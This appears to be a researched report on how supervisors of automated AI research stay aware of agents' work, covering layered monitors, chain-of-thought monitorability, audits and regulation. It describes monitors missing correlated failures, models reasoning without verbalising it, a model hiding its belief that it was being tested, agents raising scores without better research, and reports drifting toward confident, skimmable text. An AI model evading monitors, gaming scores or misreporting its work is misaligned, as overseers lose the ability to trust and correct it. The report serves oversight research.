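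People are also poor judges of their own awareness. An analysis of 37 studies found very little correlation between people's ratings of their own awareness and their test results. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46% thought Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% said it had made them more complacent. Asking supervisors whether they feel well informed is therefore a weak test of AI summaries.

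Automated reporting is meant to keep people informed, and there is some support for the idea that it can. The National Academies judge that AI is least likely to put people out of the loop when it helps them understand events, especially by combining large amounts of varied data, and most likely to when it completes a whole function, from gathering data to acting on it. A lab that automates both research and reporting has both kinds of AI.

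A pilot using autopilot can still check the altimeter, but a supervisor who learns about a project only from AI has no equivalent unless they open the logs. Endsley adds that fluent text hides the cues people normally use to judge information, such as its source, its age and whether other data conflict with it. For example, "Proofs improve the score by two points" reads the same whether it rests on one run or twelve.

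Suppose a nightly summary omits something important on one night in 20, and the supervisor checks a random half of the summaries against the logs. In a year, about 18 summaries are faulty and nine of those go unchecked. The lab then adopts a summariser that fails on one night in 200. The supervisor comes to trust it and checks only one summary in 50. About two summaries a year are now faulty, down from 18.

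But suppose a shared dataset becomes corrupted and every summary omits it. The supervisor would previously have found the problem after two nights on average, but now takes 50 nights. So the conundrum still applies when the reporting is automated. Better summaries omit fewer problems, but each omission can go unnoticed for much longer and affect many more experiments. To benefit from a better summariser without these longer delays, the lab has to keep checking even after the checks stop finding anything.

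The reports could also get worse over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes a possible feedback loop in which a tired supervisor approves reports that sound confident and are easy to skim. If the lab trains its agents on those approvals, the agents learn to write more reports like these, and the supervisor has even less reason to read closely. This position paper presents the loop as a risk, not a measured effect. The Google accident is a reason to take the risk seriously and to keep supervisors' approvals, like decision records, out of training.

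### How much gets through three layers?

Before an important event reaches a supervisor, it may have to pass through several layers. An agent has to mention it in its notes, a monitor has to flag it, and a summariser has to keep it in the morning report. If each layer passes on 90% of the important events it receives, the share that reaches the supervisor is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73, or 73%

| Each layer passes on | After 1 layer | After 3 layers | After 5 layers |
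|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 51% | 33% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 59% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 77% |
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 95% |

For 90% of important events to get through three layers, each layer would have to pass on about 96.5% of those it receives. It may be easier to remove a layer. The monitor could read the agents' logs instead of their notes, and severe alerts could go to a person without passing through the summariser. An executive who reads a summary of team leads' summaries depends on even more layers.

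### Why extra monitors can add little

Adding monitors side by side should have the opposite effect, because any one of them can raise the alarm. If three monitors each miss 10% of important events, and their misses are unrelated, only one important event in 1,000 will get past all three.

AI monitors probably tend to miss the same events, especially if they run on the same model. Suppose 8% of important events are of a kind that no monitor recognises, and each monitor misses another 2% by chance. Adding a second monitor cuts the share of missed events from 10% to just over 8%, and adding more makes almost no further difference.

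Epoch AI found in November 2026 that models preferred their own output to better human work. A monitor with the same preference might approve a poor experiment because it would have made the same choice. The finding concerned research work rather than monitoring, so it doesn't show how often monitors make this mistake. It is still a good reason to use another developer's model as the second monitor, although that model may have learned some of the same mistakes from similar data. Simple software rules and human readers also have weaknesses, but they are less likely to share the first monitor's.

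More monitors also raise more false alarms. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions a day, ten of them important, and a monitor catches nine of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The supervisor gets 109 alerts, about one in twelve of them real. If three such monitors raise false alarms independently, there are about 307 alerts, which take five hours to read at a minute each. The supervisor would then probably want another layer of AI to filter the alerts.

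### Can monitors still read agents' reasoning?

Monitors can read an agent's actions and outputs, and also its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

Pachocki (2026) explains in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI follows much the same rule as Google and tries to train its models on the results of their reasoning, not on the reasoning itself. OpenAI hid the chain of thought of its first released reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to protect that reasoning from training pressure.

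The method has never been complete. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommended more work on it while warning that it lets some misbehaviour go unnoticed. By September 2026, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing", for three reasons:

- Models' reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages to people, messages to other AIs and the use of tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of these, which blurs the line around the reasoning it wants to leave alone.
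- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and changing it.
- Models can do more without writing out any reasoning at all.

The second reason weakens an earlier reassurance from OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, which treated models' limited control over their reasoning as good news for safety.

Lindsey (2026) similarly reports in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Two competing companies have reported the same trend, and neither gains much by admitting it, so the trend is probably real. Pachocki doesn't quantify the decline, but expects confidence in monitoring to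 increasingly limit AI progress.

For supervisors, the loss would mainly affect comprehension, because logs would still show what an agent did but monitors would have less evidence of why. Projection would also become harder, because an agent's written plans help supervisors predict what it will do next.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers are trying to replace some of the lost evidence by reading activations, the numbers inside a model while it works. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of the model being studied. One learns to turn an activation into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards them for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the original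 activation.

Researchers used the method before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where Claude believed it was in a test but didn't say so. A monitor that read only Claude's written reasoning would have missed these cases. The method's training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to understand, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

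Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on such tools, according to Lindsey. Its interpretability team has moved away from its older aim of fully explaining how models work and towards research of this kind, which it expects to help with safety within 18 months. The team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The tools' descriptions of AI are also written by AI, so supervisors should treat them as leads to follow up.

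### The case for AI assistance

Even with these weaknesses, AI readers can greatly improve a supervisor's awareness, because supervisors can rarely read everything themselves. The researcher with eight agents had time to check 20 of their 240 daily decisions. If she picked them at random, she would see about 8% of the important ones. Three layers that each pass on 90% of the important decisions would show her 73%, almost nine times as many.

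Monitors also work overnight, so they can raise an alarm while there is still time to stop a run. People alone could not have done Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts. An agent that answers questions lets a supervisor follow up a suspicion in seconds. For example, the supervisor could ask which finished runs used a faulty dataset, then open two of them to check.

An obvious objection to AI summaries and monitors is that they rely on AI to reveal the faults of AI. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), Fortune's AI editor makes a similar complaint about Pachocki's view that the world needs more capable AI to defend it against dangerous AI, calling the argument circular. The objection is strong if supervisors have no other source of information, but much weaker if they regularly compare the AI's output with evidence that no AI has selected.

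### Random reading and planted problems

The researcher already sets aside five of her 20 daily readings for a random sample. If she draws the sample from decisions that the monitors did not flag, it tests the monitors too. After four working weeks, she will have read 100 of these decisions. If none contained an important problem, she can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of unflagged decisions do. That rules out a badly broken monitor, but at 3%, the monitors could still miss six or seven important problems among each day's 220 unflagged decisions.

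She can also compare the summary with the logs behind it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends this as a way to find agents whose accounts differ from their actions. The paper also suggests that people record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation. For example, the researcher might look at the raw scores for five minutes and write down whether she would scale up before she opens the summary. If she reads the recommendation first, she is more likely to look for reasons to agree with it.

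For rare failures, the lab can plant faults in live projects, as in the simulated trials. Someone outside the project adds a harmless fault to the record and checks whether it reaches the supervisor. If it doesn't, the lab traces which layer dropped it. The person who plants the faults needs to keep a separate list of them and remove each one promptly, so that nobody builds on a false result.

A test that uses planted problems should continue until a person responds. Bodkin and colleagues note that an existing proposal for testing labs' oversight focuses more on whether automated systems would notice sabotage than on whether the people involved understand what is going on. A monitor might catch a fault and send a clear alert that the supervisor dismisses in two seconds. Making the monitor better at catching faults would not fix that, but fewer false alarms or a rest for the supervisor might.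 Planted problems also make real ones seem less rare, which gives people a reason to keep looking.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* acknowledges that measuring how staff review work, as these tests do, is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a lab could use the data to judge their performance. If missing a planted fault could harm their careers, staff might flag everything, and the alerts would become useless. The lab should use the results to improve the reports and reduce workloads, not to rank people.

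Planted problems also help supervisors estimate the chance that something is wrong when nothing is reported. If the lab plants 30 faults and 22 reach the supervisor, the estimated catch rate is 73%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 86%. If a serious problem occurs on one night in ten and there are no false alarms, a night with no reports would leave about a 3% chance that something is wrong, or between 1.5% and 5% across that confidence interval. The true chance may be higher, because the lab can only plant the kinds of problem that someone has thought of.

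## How much awareness is enough, and who needs it?

A lab that plants 30 faults and finds that 22 reach the supervisor must still decide whether 22 is enough. Researchers have proposed three ways to set a standard. A lab can compare the oversight it needs with the oversight it achieves, define a minimum that people must understand, or question people about their work and pause the work if they cannot explain it.

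### Oversight needed and oversight achieved

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define an oversight gap:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

They treat capacity, which is what people and their tools could achieve, as a separate quantity because a lab may not use all of it. Suppose the researcher with eight agents should check 60 of their 240 daily decisions. She can check 20 in her hour of reading, but on a busy day she checks only 12, which leaves a gap of 48. Using the full hour would reduce the gap to 40. To close the rest, the lab would have to give her more time, better tools or fewer agents.

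Automation affects both how much oversight is needed and how much people can provide. Faster agents produce more work to review, and faster progress makes each choice more consequential. If agents made fewer errors than people, less of their work would need checking. Agents also free researchers from routine tasks, but Chan and colleagues note that researchers may spend the extra time making models more capable instead of overseeing agents.

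The formula does not determine how much oversight a lab needs. Chan and colleagues deliberately look at changes in the need, because people disagree about how much speed or money to give up for safety. A lab can therefore learn that its gap is growing, but not whether the gap is acceptable.

Three of their 14 metrics are the most relevant to supervisors' awareness. One is how researchers spend their time. Software would classify the activity on each researcher's screen, such as writing code or reviewing an agent's output, and the lab would report the mean and median share of time spent on each activity. The lab needs both figures because a few researchers can raise the mean. If nine researchers spend 2% of their time on review and the tenth spends 60%, the mean is 7.8% but the median is 2%. The software would also miss time spent thinking about a result away from the screen, and it could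 not tell whether someone was reading the screen or only looking at it.

The metric for high-stakes decisions is a survey that people fill in when they scale up a training run, divide computing power or release a model. They report whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the memo or made a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged. The survey can also cover how people checked the AI's contribution. A lab could add these questions to the form that executives already sign. The answers may understate AI's role, since few executives want to report approving a model's recommendation unchanged.

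The third metric tracks defects in a random sample of agents' code, analyses and monitoring logs. For each defect, the lab records how serious it was, how closely a person had reviewed the work, and how long it went unnoticed. Suppose staff read 100 analyses closely and skim another 100, and a later recheck finds defects in 4 of the first group and 12 of the second. Close reading then seems to prevent eight defects per hundred analyses. The lab should choose at random which analyses get a close reading. People tend to read risky work more closely, so without random selection, close reading would look less useful than it is.

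Defect counts have a serious weakness as a measure of awareness. A lab whose staff stop noticing defects will record fewer of them and appear to improve. Planting faults corrects for this, because the lab knows how many there were to find.

### The least a person should understand

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a minimum level of understanding that they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. It depends on the field and the role, and consists of what a person needs for three abilities:

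- Verification is testing an AI's output instead of accepting it because it sounds right. In the overnight example, the researcher would ask whether a two-point gain could be luck.
- Reconstruction is rebuilding the reasoning under time pressure and without an AI summary. She could explain which runs the agents compared and which earlier results they relied on.
- Boundary awareness is recognising when to stop or call someone else. She would refuse to scale up a result that rested on 20 test questions.

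Strength in one ability does not make up for weakness in another. For example, a researcher who can explain every run but never doubts promising results will still scale up a false result.

The minimum awareness a supervisor needs is well short of being able to do the work by hand. A programmer has to know what the program assumes and how it could fail, but may forget the language's syntax. Lin and colleagues propose checking this understanding periodically without AI help, for example by planting a bug and asking the person to diagnose it. A typical sign that someone lacks it is that they hand every bug to another agent.

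Lin and colleagues also argue that oversight tends to collapse suddenly once understanding falls below the threshold. While all is well, AI fills the gaps in people's knowledge, so nobody notices the loss until something unusual happens and they have to reason for themselves. The delay in noticing is plausible, but *Position* reports no measurements of a sudden collapse. A team that slowly loses understanding would probably fail at hard problems before easy ones. Even if the decline is gradual, a lab can set a minimum level of understanding, just as a driving test has a pass mark although skill varies smoothly.

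The minimum should not be set as a number of facts. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues point out in *State-of-Science*, a review of situation awareness research, that experts often have simpler mental pictures of a situation than novices because they group details into meaningful patterns. A researcher who knows that all six crashes came from long proofs may be better informed than one who can recite the error message from each. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) makes the related point that whether understanding is adequate depends on who has it, what it is about and what it is for.

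### Audits that can pause the work

Bodkin and colleagues found that reviewers of public AI code now write fewer comments per line. They propose enforcing a minimum level of awareness through comprehension audits. An independent auditor picks a contribution, meaning work that changes the lab's products or beliefs, such as an experiment and its conclusion. A single contribution may include hundreds of agent runs. The people who directed the work and accepted its results then answer questions for up to about 90 minutes, as in a thesis defence. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or produce answers. They get too little notice to learn what they should already have known.

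Nobody has to know everything, but at least one contributor must be able to answer on each important aspect. How deep the answers must go depends on the subject:

| Tier | Subjects | What contributors must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the software behaves, how the team worked and made decisions | A thorough explanation, including how the work could fail |
| Familiarity | Main findings, analysis of results | Good knowledge of the results, the anomalies and how the team responded |
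| Limited | The model's internal workings and the root causes of its behaviour | No more than the field as a whole understands |

Auditors learn much of what they need from follow-up questions. In an invented example, a team's software chooses the best version of a model and passes it to other teams. The lead explains the design well and says that the software excludes runs that stop early. The auditor asks to see where in the code this happens. The software actually fills in the missing scores for those runs with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could be chosen. The team fails the audit, although people had reviewed every code change.

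| Outcome | Reason | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Adequate answers on everything the auditors examined | Optional recommendations |
| Conditional pass | A gap in a less important area, or one that a departing colleague left | A manager gets a deadline to close the gap, and the auditors check again |
| Failure | A serious gap in something important, or a pattern of weak answers | The team pauses development and any release that depends on the work until auditors verify a remedy |
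| Unable to assess | The meeting did not happen in time | The same restrictions as a failure, until it happens |

After repeated failures, a unit would lose its authority to release anything and would have to withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal.

A team can pass the audit even if its research is wrong. In another invented example, an engineer sees a score swing by six points, reruns the test and reports only the second result. The engineer can describe all this but cannot justify leaving out the first run. The team passes, with advice to be more rigorous, because the audit treats errors of scientific judgement separately from a lack of understanding. Bodkin and colleagues sensibly want to give people no reason to hide such errors. But an executive about to pay for a larger training run also needs to know whether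 the result is sound, and would need another way to check.

### How many audits are enough?

Suppose a fraction f of a lab's contributions would fail an audit. An auditor who picks one at random has a 1 − f chance of seeing a pass. The chance that n random audits all pass is (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance p of catching at least one failure is:

p = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Solving for n gives:

n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − f)

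If 10% of contributions would fail an audit and the lab wants a 90% chance of catching at least one, it needs to audit 22 contributions (ln(0.1) ÷ ln(0.9) ≈ 21.9, rounded up).

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The formula assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If well-prepared teams persuade auditors to pass three in ten failures, auditors will fail only 7% of contributions instead of 10%, and the lab will need 32 audits. The work also has to be chosen at random from across the whole lab. If all the failures are in one team out of ten, and auditors do 11 audits in each of two teams, they have only a 20% chance of visiting the team with the failures.

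A supervisor who catches one failure still knows little about how common failures are. If two of 22 contributions fail, the estimated rate is 9%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 29%. That estimate is enough to justify a closer look but too imprecise for comparing failure rates from one quarter to the next.

Comprehension audits are untested. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits, without binding consequences. They estimate that it would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or roughly 45 and seven hours per audit, excluding the auditors' initial training and setting up their access. A pilot could show whether two auditors give the same grade, which they should do at least 90% of the time. But if every team passed, the lab could not tell whether its staff understood their work or the auditors asked poor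 questions. Auditing a few contributions with planted faults would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Whose awareness counts?

A team doing an audit can pool its knowledge, but a supervisor often has to decide alone. Human factors researchers disagree about whether situation awareness is a property of each person or of the whole system of people and tools.

In Endsley's account, a team has good situation awareness if every member knows what they need to know for their own job. The National Academies conclude from this that it is not enough for some members to have a piece of information if the person who needs it does not. People whose jobs overlap also need the same understanding of the parts they share, which Endsley calls shared situation awareness. For example, a researcher and the lead who funds the project should agree on how many of its gains have held up when the experiments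 were repeated.

Neville Stanton treats awareness as a property of the whole system. Instruments, software and records can hold part of it, and the system is aware if the right knowledge comes into use when a task requires it. Stanton and colleagues discuss the crash of Air France flight 447, in which ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The crew did not know why it had disconnected, which control movements would steady the aircraft, or that the aircraft had stalled and was falling fast. An investigator who looks only for the pilots' mistakes may overlook information the cockpit failed to provide.

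Salmon, one of Stanton's coauthors, argues that a person cannot lose awareness that no one could have held alone. In his experience, failures most often occur when people and machines exchange information. *Distributed situation awareness* (Salmon and Plant, 2022) extends the idea to organisations and societies.

In 2015, Endsley argued that objections to the individual account rest on misunderstandings of it. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, agreed and stressed that projection is important and difficult. Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that attributing awareness to machines is controversial. They recommend choosing an account to fit the problem, since no single one suits every case.

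That advice works well for the break-in at Hugging Face, where what one OpenAI team saw in May never reached the leaders in July. To fix the problem, a lab needs both Stanton's account, to find the broken link between the teams, and Endsley's, to identify who needed the information and did not have it.

Stanton's account becomes risky if a lab uses it to excuse a supervisor who knows nothing, on the grounds that the logs contain everything. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* counts a repository that contains an answer as a resource. A group understands something only if its members can also find and combine the relevant expertise, examine disagreements, and keep these abilities as people come and go, so a log that nobody can interpret is not enough.

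For the four supervisor roles, Endsley's account suggests checking what the person making the decision must know, while Stanton's suggests checking what information others can hold and where it might get lost.

| Role | Must know personally | Colleagues or tools can hold | Where information is likely to get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | What the agents compared, how many attempts they made and whether luck could explain the result | Settings and logs for each run | The agents' summary leaves out failed runs |
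| Lead | Which gains have survived a repeat and what each project is likely to add | Computing use for each job | A researcher reports a gain without its uncertainty |
| Safety officer | What the agents can reach, which warning signs have already appeared and how to stop the work | Full transcripts and access records | One team's sighting never reaches the person who approves a restart |
| Executive | The main evidence for and against, how uncertain it is and who can explain each part | Code and details of individual experiments | Each layer of summary drops a few caveats |

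The executive's last item is easy to underrate. An executive cannot check a long chain of agent work, but can ask who understands each step and, if no one answers, treat that as a reason to wait.

Not every supervisor needs live information. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into a real-time layer for individual outputs, a systemic layer for patterns over days or weeks, and a compliance layer for rules and contracts. A lead can work mostly from weekly patterns, but a safety officer may have to move between layers within an hour, because the right response to one alert depends on whether similar ones came before.

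### What gets lost in handovers

Agents keep working when people go home, so any long project involves handovers. According to the National Academies, awareness suffers in teams that form for a short task because members work different shifts, join and leave at different times, use different terms, and often do not know one another well enough to judge what a colleague needs to be told.

Logs record what happened, but they often leave out researchers' doubts. Suppose a researcher going on leave suspects that the scoring rule favours short answers. She has not tested the idea, so her handover note, though accurate, says only that 12 runs remain and the best mixture leads by two points. Her colleague then scales up the mixture, which he would not have done if he had known about her suspicion.

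A useful handover note includes what the writer doubts, which explanations they have ruled out and what would make them stop the work. The person taking over should explain the situation back to the writer, who will find it easier to hear a gap than to notice one in their own note. When one agent takes over from another, the lab should also record which doubts the first agent passed on. Otherwise, the supervisor may inherit a project that looks more certain with every handover.

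When an expert leaves for good, Bodkin and colleagues would let others continue the work for a limited time before they have to show that they understand it. They suggest two months for important systems, which could be too long when agents do the work. Eight agents running day and night would complete 1,440 eight-hour workdays in 60 days, more than a person does in five years. A limit on the amount of new work, such as one large training run, would suit automated research better than a time limit.

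### Is it enough to check the results?

Meeting any of these standards takes effort, and one can reasonably argue that people need only check what the research produces. Programmers rely on compilers to translate their code into machine instructions, which they rarely read. Chan and colleagues make the same comparison in suggesting that AI could improve oversight by letting people work at a higher level. The engineer who oversaw Claude's 800 fixes could judge them largely by the fall in errors.

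Checking results works if the test measures what people care about, the agent cannot influence it, and mistakes show up before they do much damage. Compilers meet these conditions because millions of programs test them every day. Research often does not meet them. In both Anthropic's project and Epoch AI's test, agents found ways to raise their scores without doing better research.

Even checking results requires some understanding. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, point out that an audit of past errors works only if it can identify what happened. They distinguish reviewers who slip from reviewers who lack the knowledge to recognise a failure. A second reviewer may catch a slip, but additional reviewers with the same gap in their knowledge will miss the same fault.

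A related objection is that people will need to understand less as AI improves. Lin and colleagues reply that fewer failures give people less practice, which leaves them less prepared for the rare serious one. This is a good reason to maintain skills for decisions that could do great harm, but a weaker one for small, reversible work such as Karpathy's five-minute experiments, where practice could take more time than the mistakes it prevents. Bodkin and colleagues take the stricter view that AI review cannot replace human understanding in AI research until someone makes a strong, evidence-based case that it is safe.

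### The cost in speed

Checking results takes time away from new research, but so do false starts. Suppose a lead spends one day checking each result before scaling it up. If one result in ten would otherwise lead to 15 wasted days, the check saves a day and a half on average, which speeds up the research. If only one in thirty would, the check saves half a day on average, less than the day it takes, and so slows the research down. The risk of harm to people outside the lab may still justify the delay.

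Lin and colleagues suggest keeping most checks light and adding more when work is new, uncertain or high-stakes. When there are too many prompts, people skip them or give the same answer every time. Supervisors will soon answer "Have you verified this result?" with a tick out of habit, but a question about why the agents dropped runs 14 to 19 is hard to answer without looking at the runs.

Competition discourages careful checking because a lab that does it may fall behind one that does not, even if both would prefer that everyone checked. Bodkin and colleagues therefore see common standards backed by outside mandates as the best protection against labs gradually weakening their audits.

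### Blame without control

Supervisors may also take the blame for failures they had no real chance to prevent. Bodkin and colleagues discuss this using Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In a lab, the person blamed might be a researcher who had an hour to review 240 decisions and approved a bad one.

Lin and colleagues answer that accountability should depend on what a person can verify and change. If nobody could do the job properly, the organisation has to redesign the work, narrow the role or give the responsibility to people who can fulfil it. In this example, that could mean using fewer agents, adding a second reviewer, or holding the manager who set the workload accountable for the error.

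Under the proposed audits, findings would not affect anyone's performance review, and contributors would share responsibility for understanding. These protections may be hard to maintain, because when a failed audit delays a launch, colleagues will know whose answers caused the delay, whatever the official policy says. Senior staff could help by going through audits themselves.

### Authority and time to act

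A supervisor can fully understand a problem and still be unable to do anything about it. Gaube and colleagues say that intervening requires both the understanding to see that action is needed and enough control to carry it out. They warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

In the earlier example, a faulty run would overwrite a shared dataset within two hours, and staff need 40 minutes to judge the warning and stop the run. If they must also get a manager's approval, which takes 90 minutes at night, the response takes 130 minutes, so even an instant warning would come too late. Letting the person on call stop the run without approval would help, but better monitoring would not.

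Formal authority to stop a run may also not be enough. Supervisors will wait for more evidence if stopping a run that turns out to be harmless damages their standing. A lab can reduce this pressure by deciding in advance which signs justify a halt, as OpenAI has now done for severe alerts, and by treating unnecessary halts as a normal part of supervision.

Limited understanding, as well as speed, can keep supervisors from stepping in while agents work. Manheim and Homewood doubt that anyone can meaningfully oversee AI's changes to complex code in real time, because even the developers often do not understand what a change will do. In such cases the lab should require the most understanding from whoever sets the agents' permissions.

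### What the rules require

Some industries already require people in particular roles to have certain knowledge. Bodkin and colleagues mention the licensing of nuclear plant operators and the rules for people who certify medicines. They found no published scheme that requires developers of the most advanced AI to show that the responsible people understand what they are building before the work can continue.

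Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to defining how much awareness is enough. It requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' abilities and limits. Bodkin and colleagues note that the article does not specify well how much understanding is enough. Manheim and Homewood add that the Act assumes, without giving evidence, that human oversight works, and leaves standards bodies to define it.

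Article 14 of the EU AI Act will rarely apply to automated AI research. It covers high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and the Act exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a system reaches the market. Article 14 also concerns the AI system itself, so a supervisor could know an agent's limits well and still not know what it did last night.

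American state laws focus on documents and reports. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The frameworks must also cover catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models, which could include automated research. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

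A duty to report an incident is different from a duty to notice it. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so a lab could miss an incident for months and still report it on time.

The White House commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and could include a test of what supervisors know.

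| Rule | Duty to document, report or undergo an audit | Duty to understand |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Other articles cover records and documentation | Design must enable overseers to understand the system, but only for high-risk uses |
| California SB 53 | Published framework; incident reports within 15 days | No test of supervisors' knowledge |
| New York RAISE Act | Published framework; incident reports within 72 hours | No test of supervisors' knowledge |
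| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | No test of supervisors' knowledge |
| White House commitments | Safety teams and outside auditors by the end of 2026 | None so far; standards due in January 2027 |

Bodkin and colleagues want developers to write the details of comprehension audits into their safety frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. If a large developer included a promise to pause work that nobody can explain, that promise would have legal force in California, which may also make labs reluctant to publish one.
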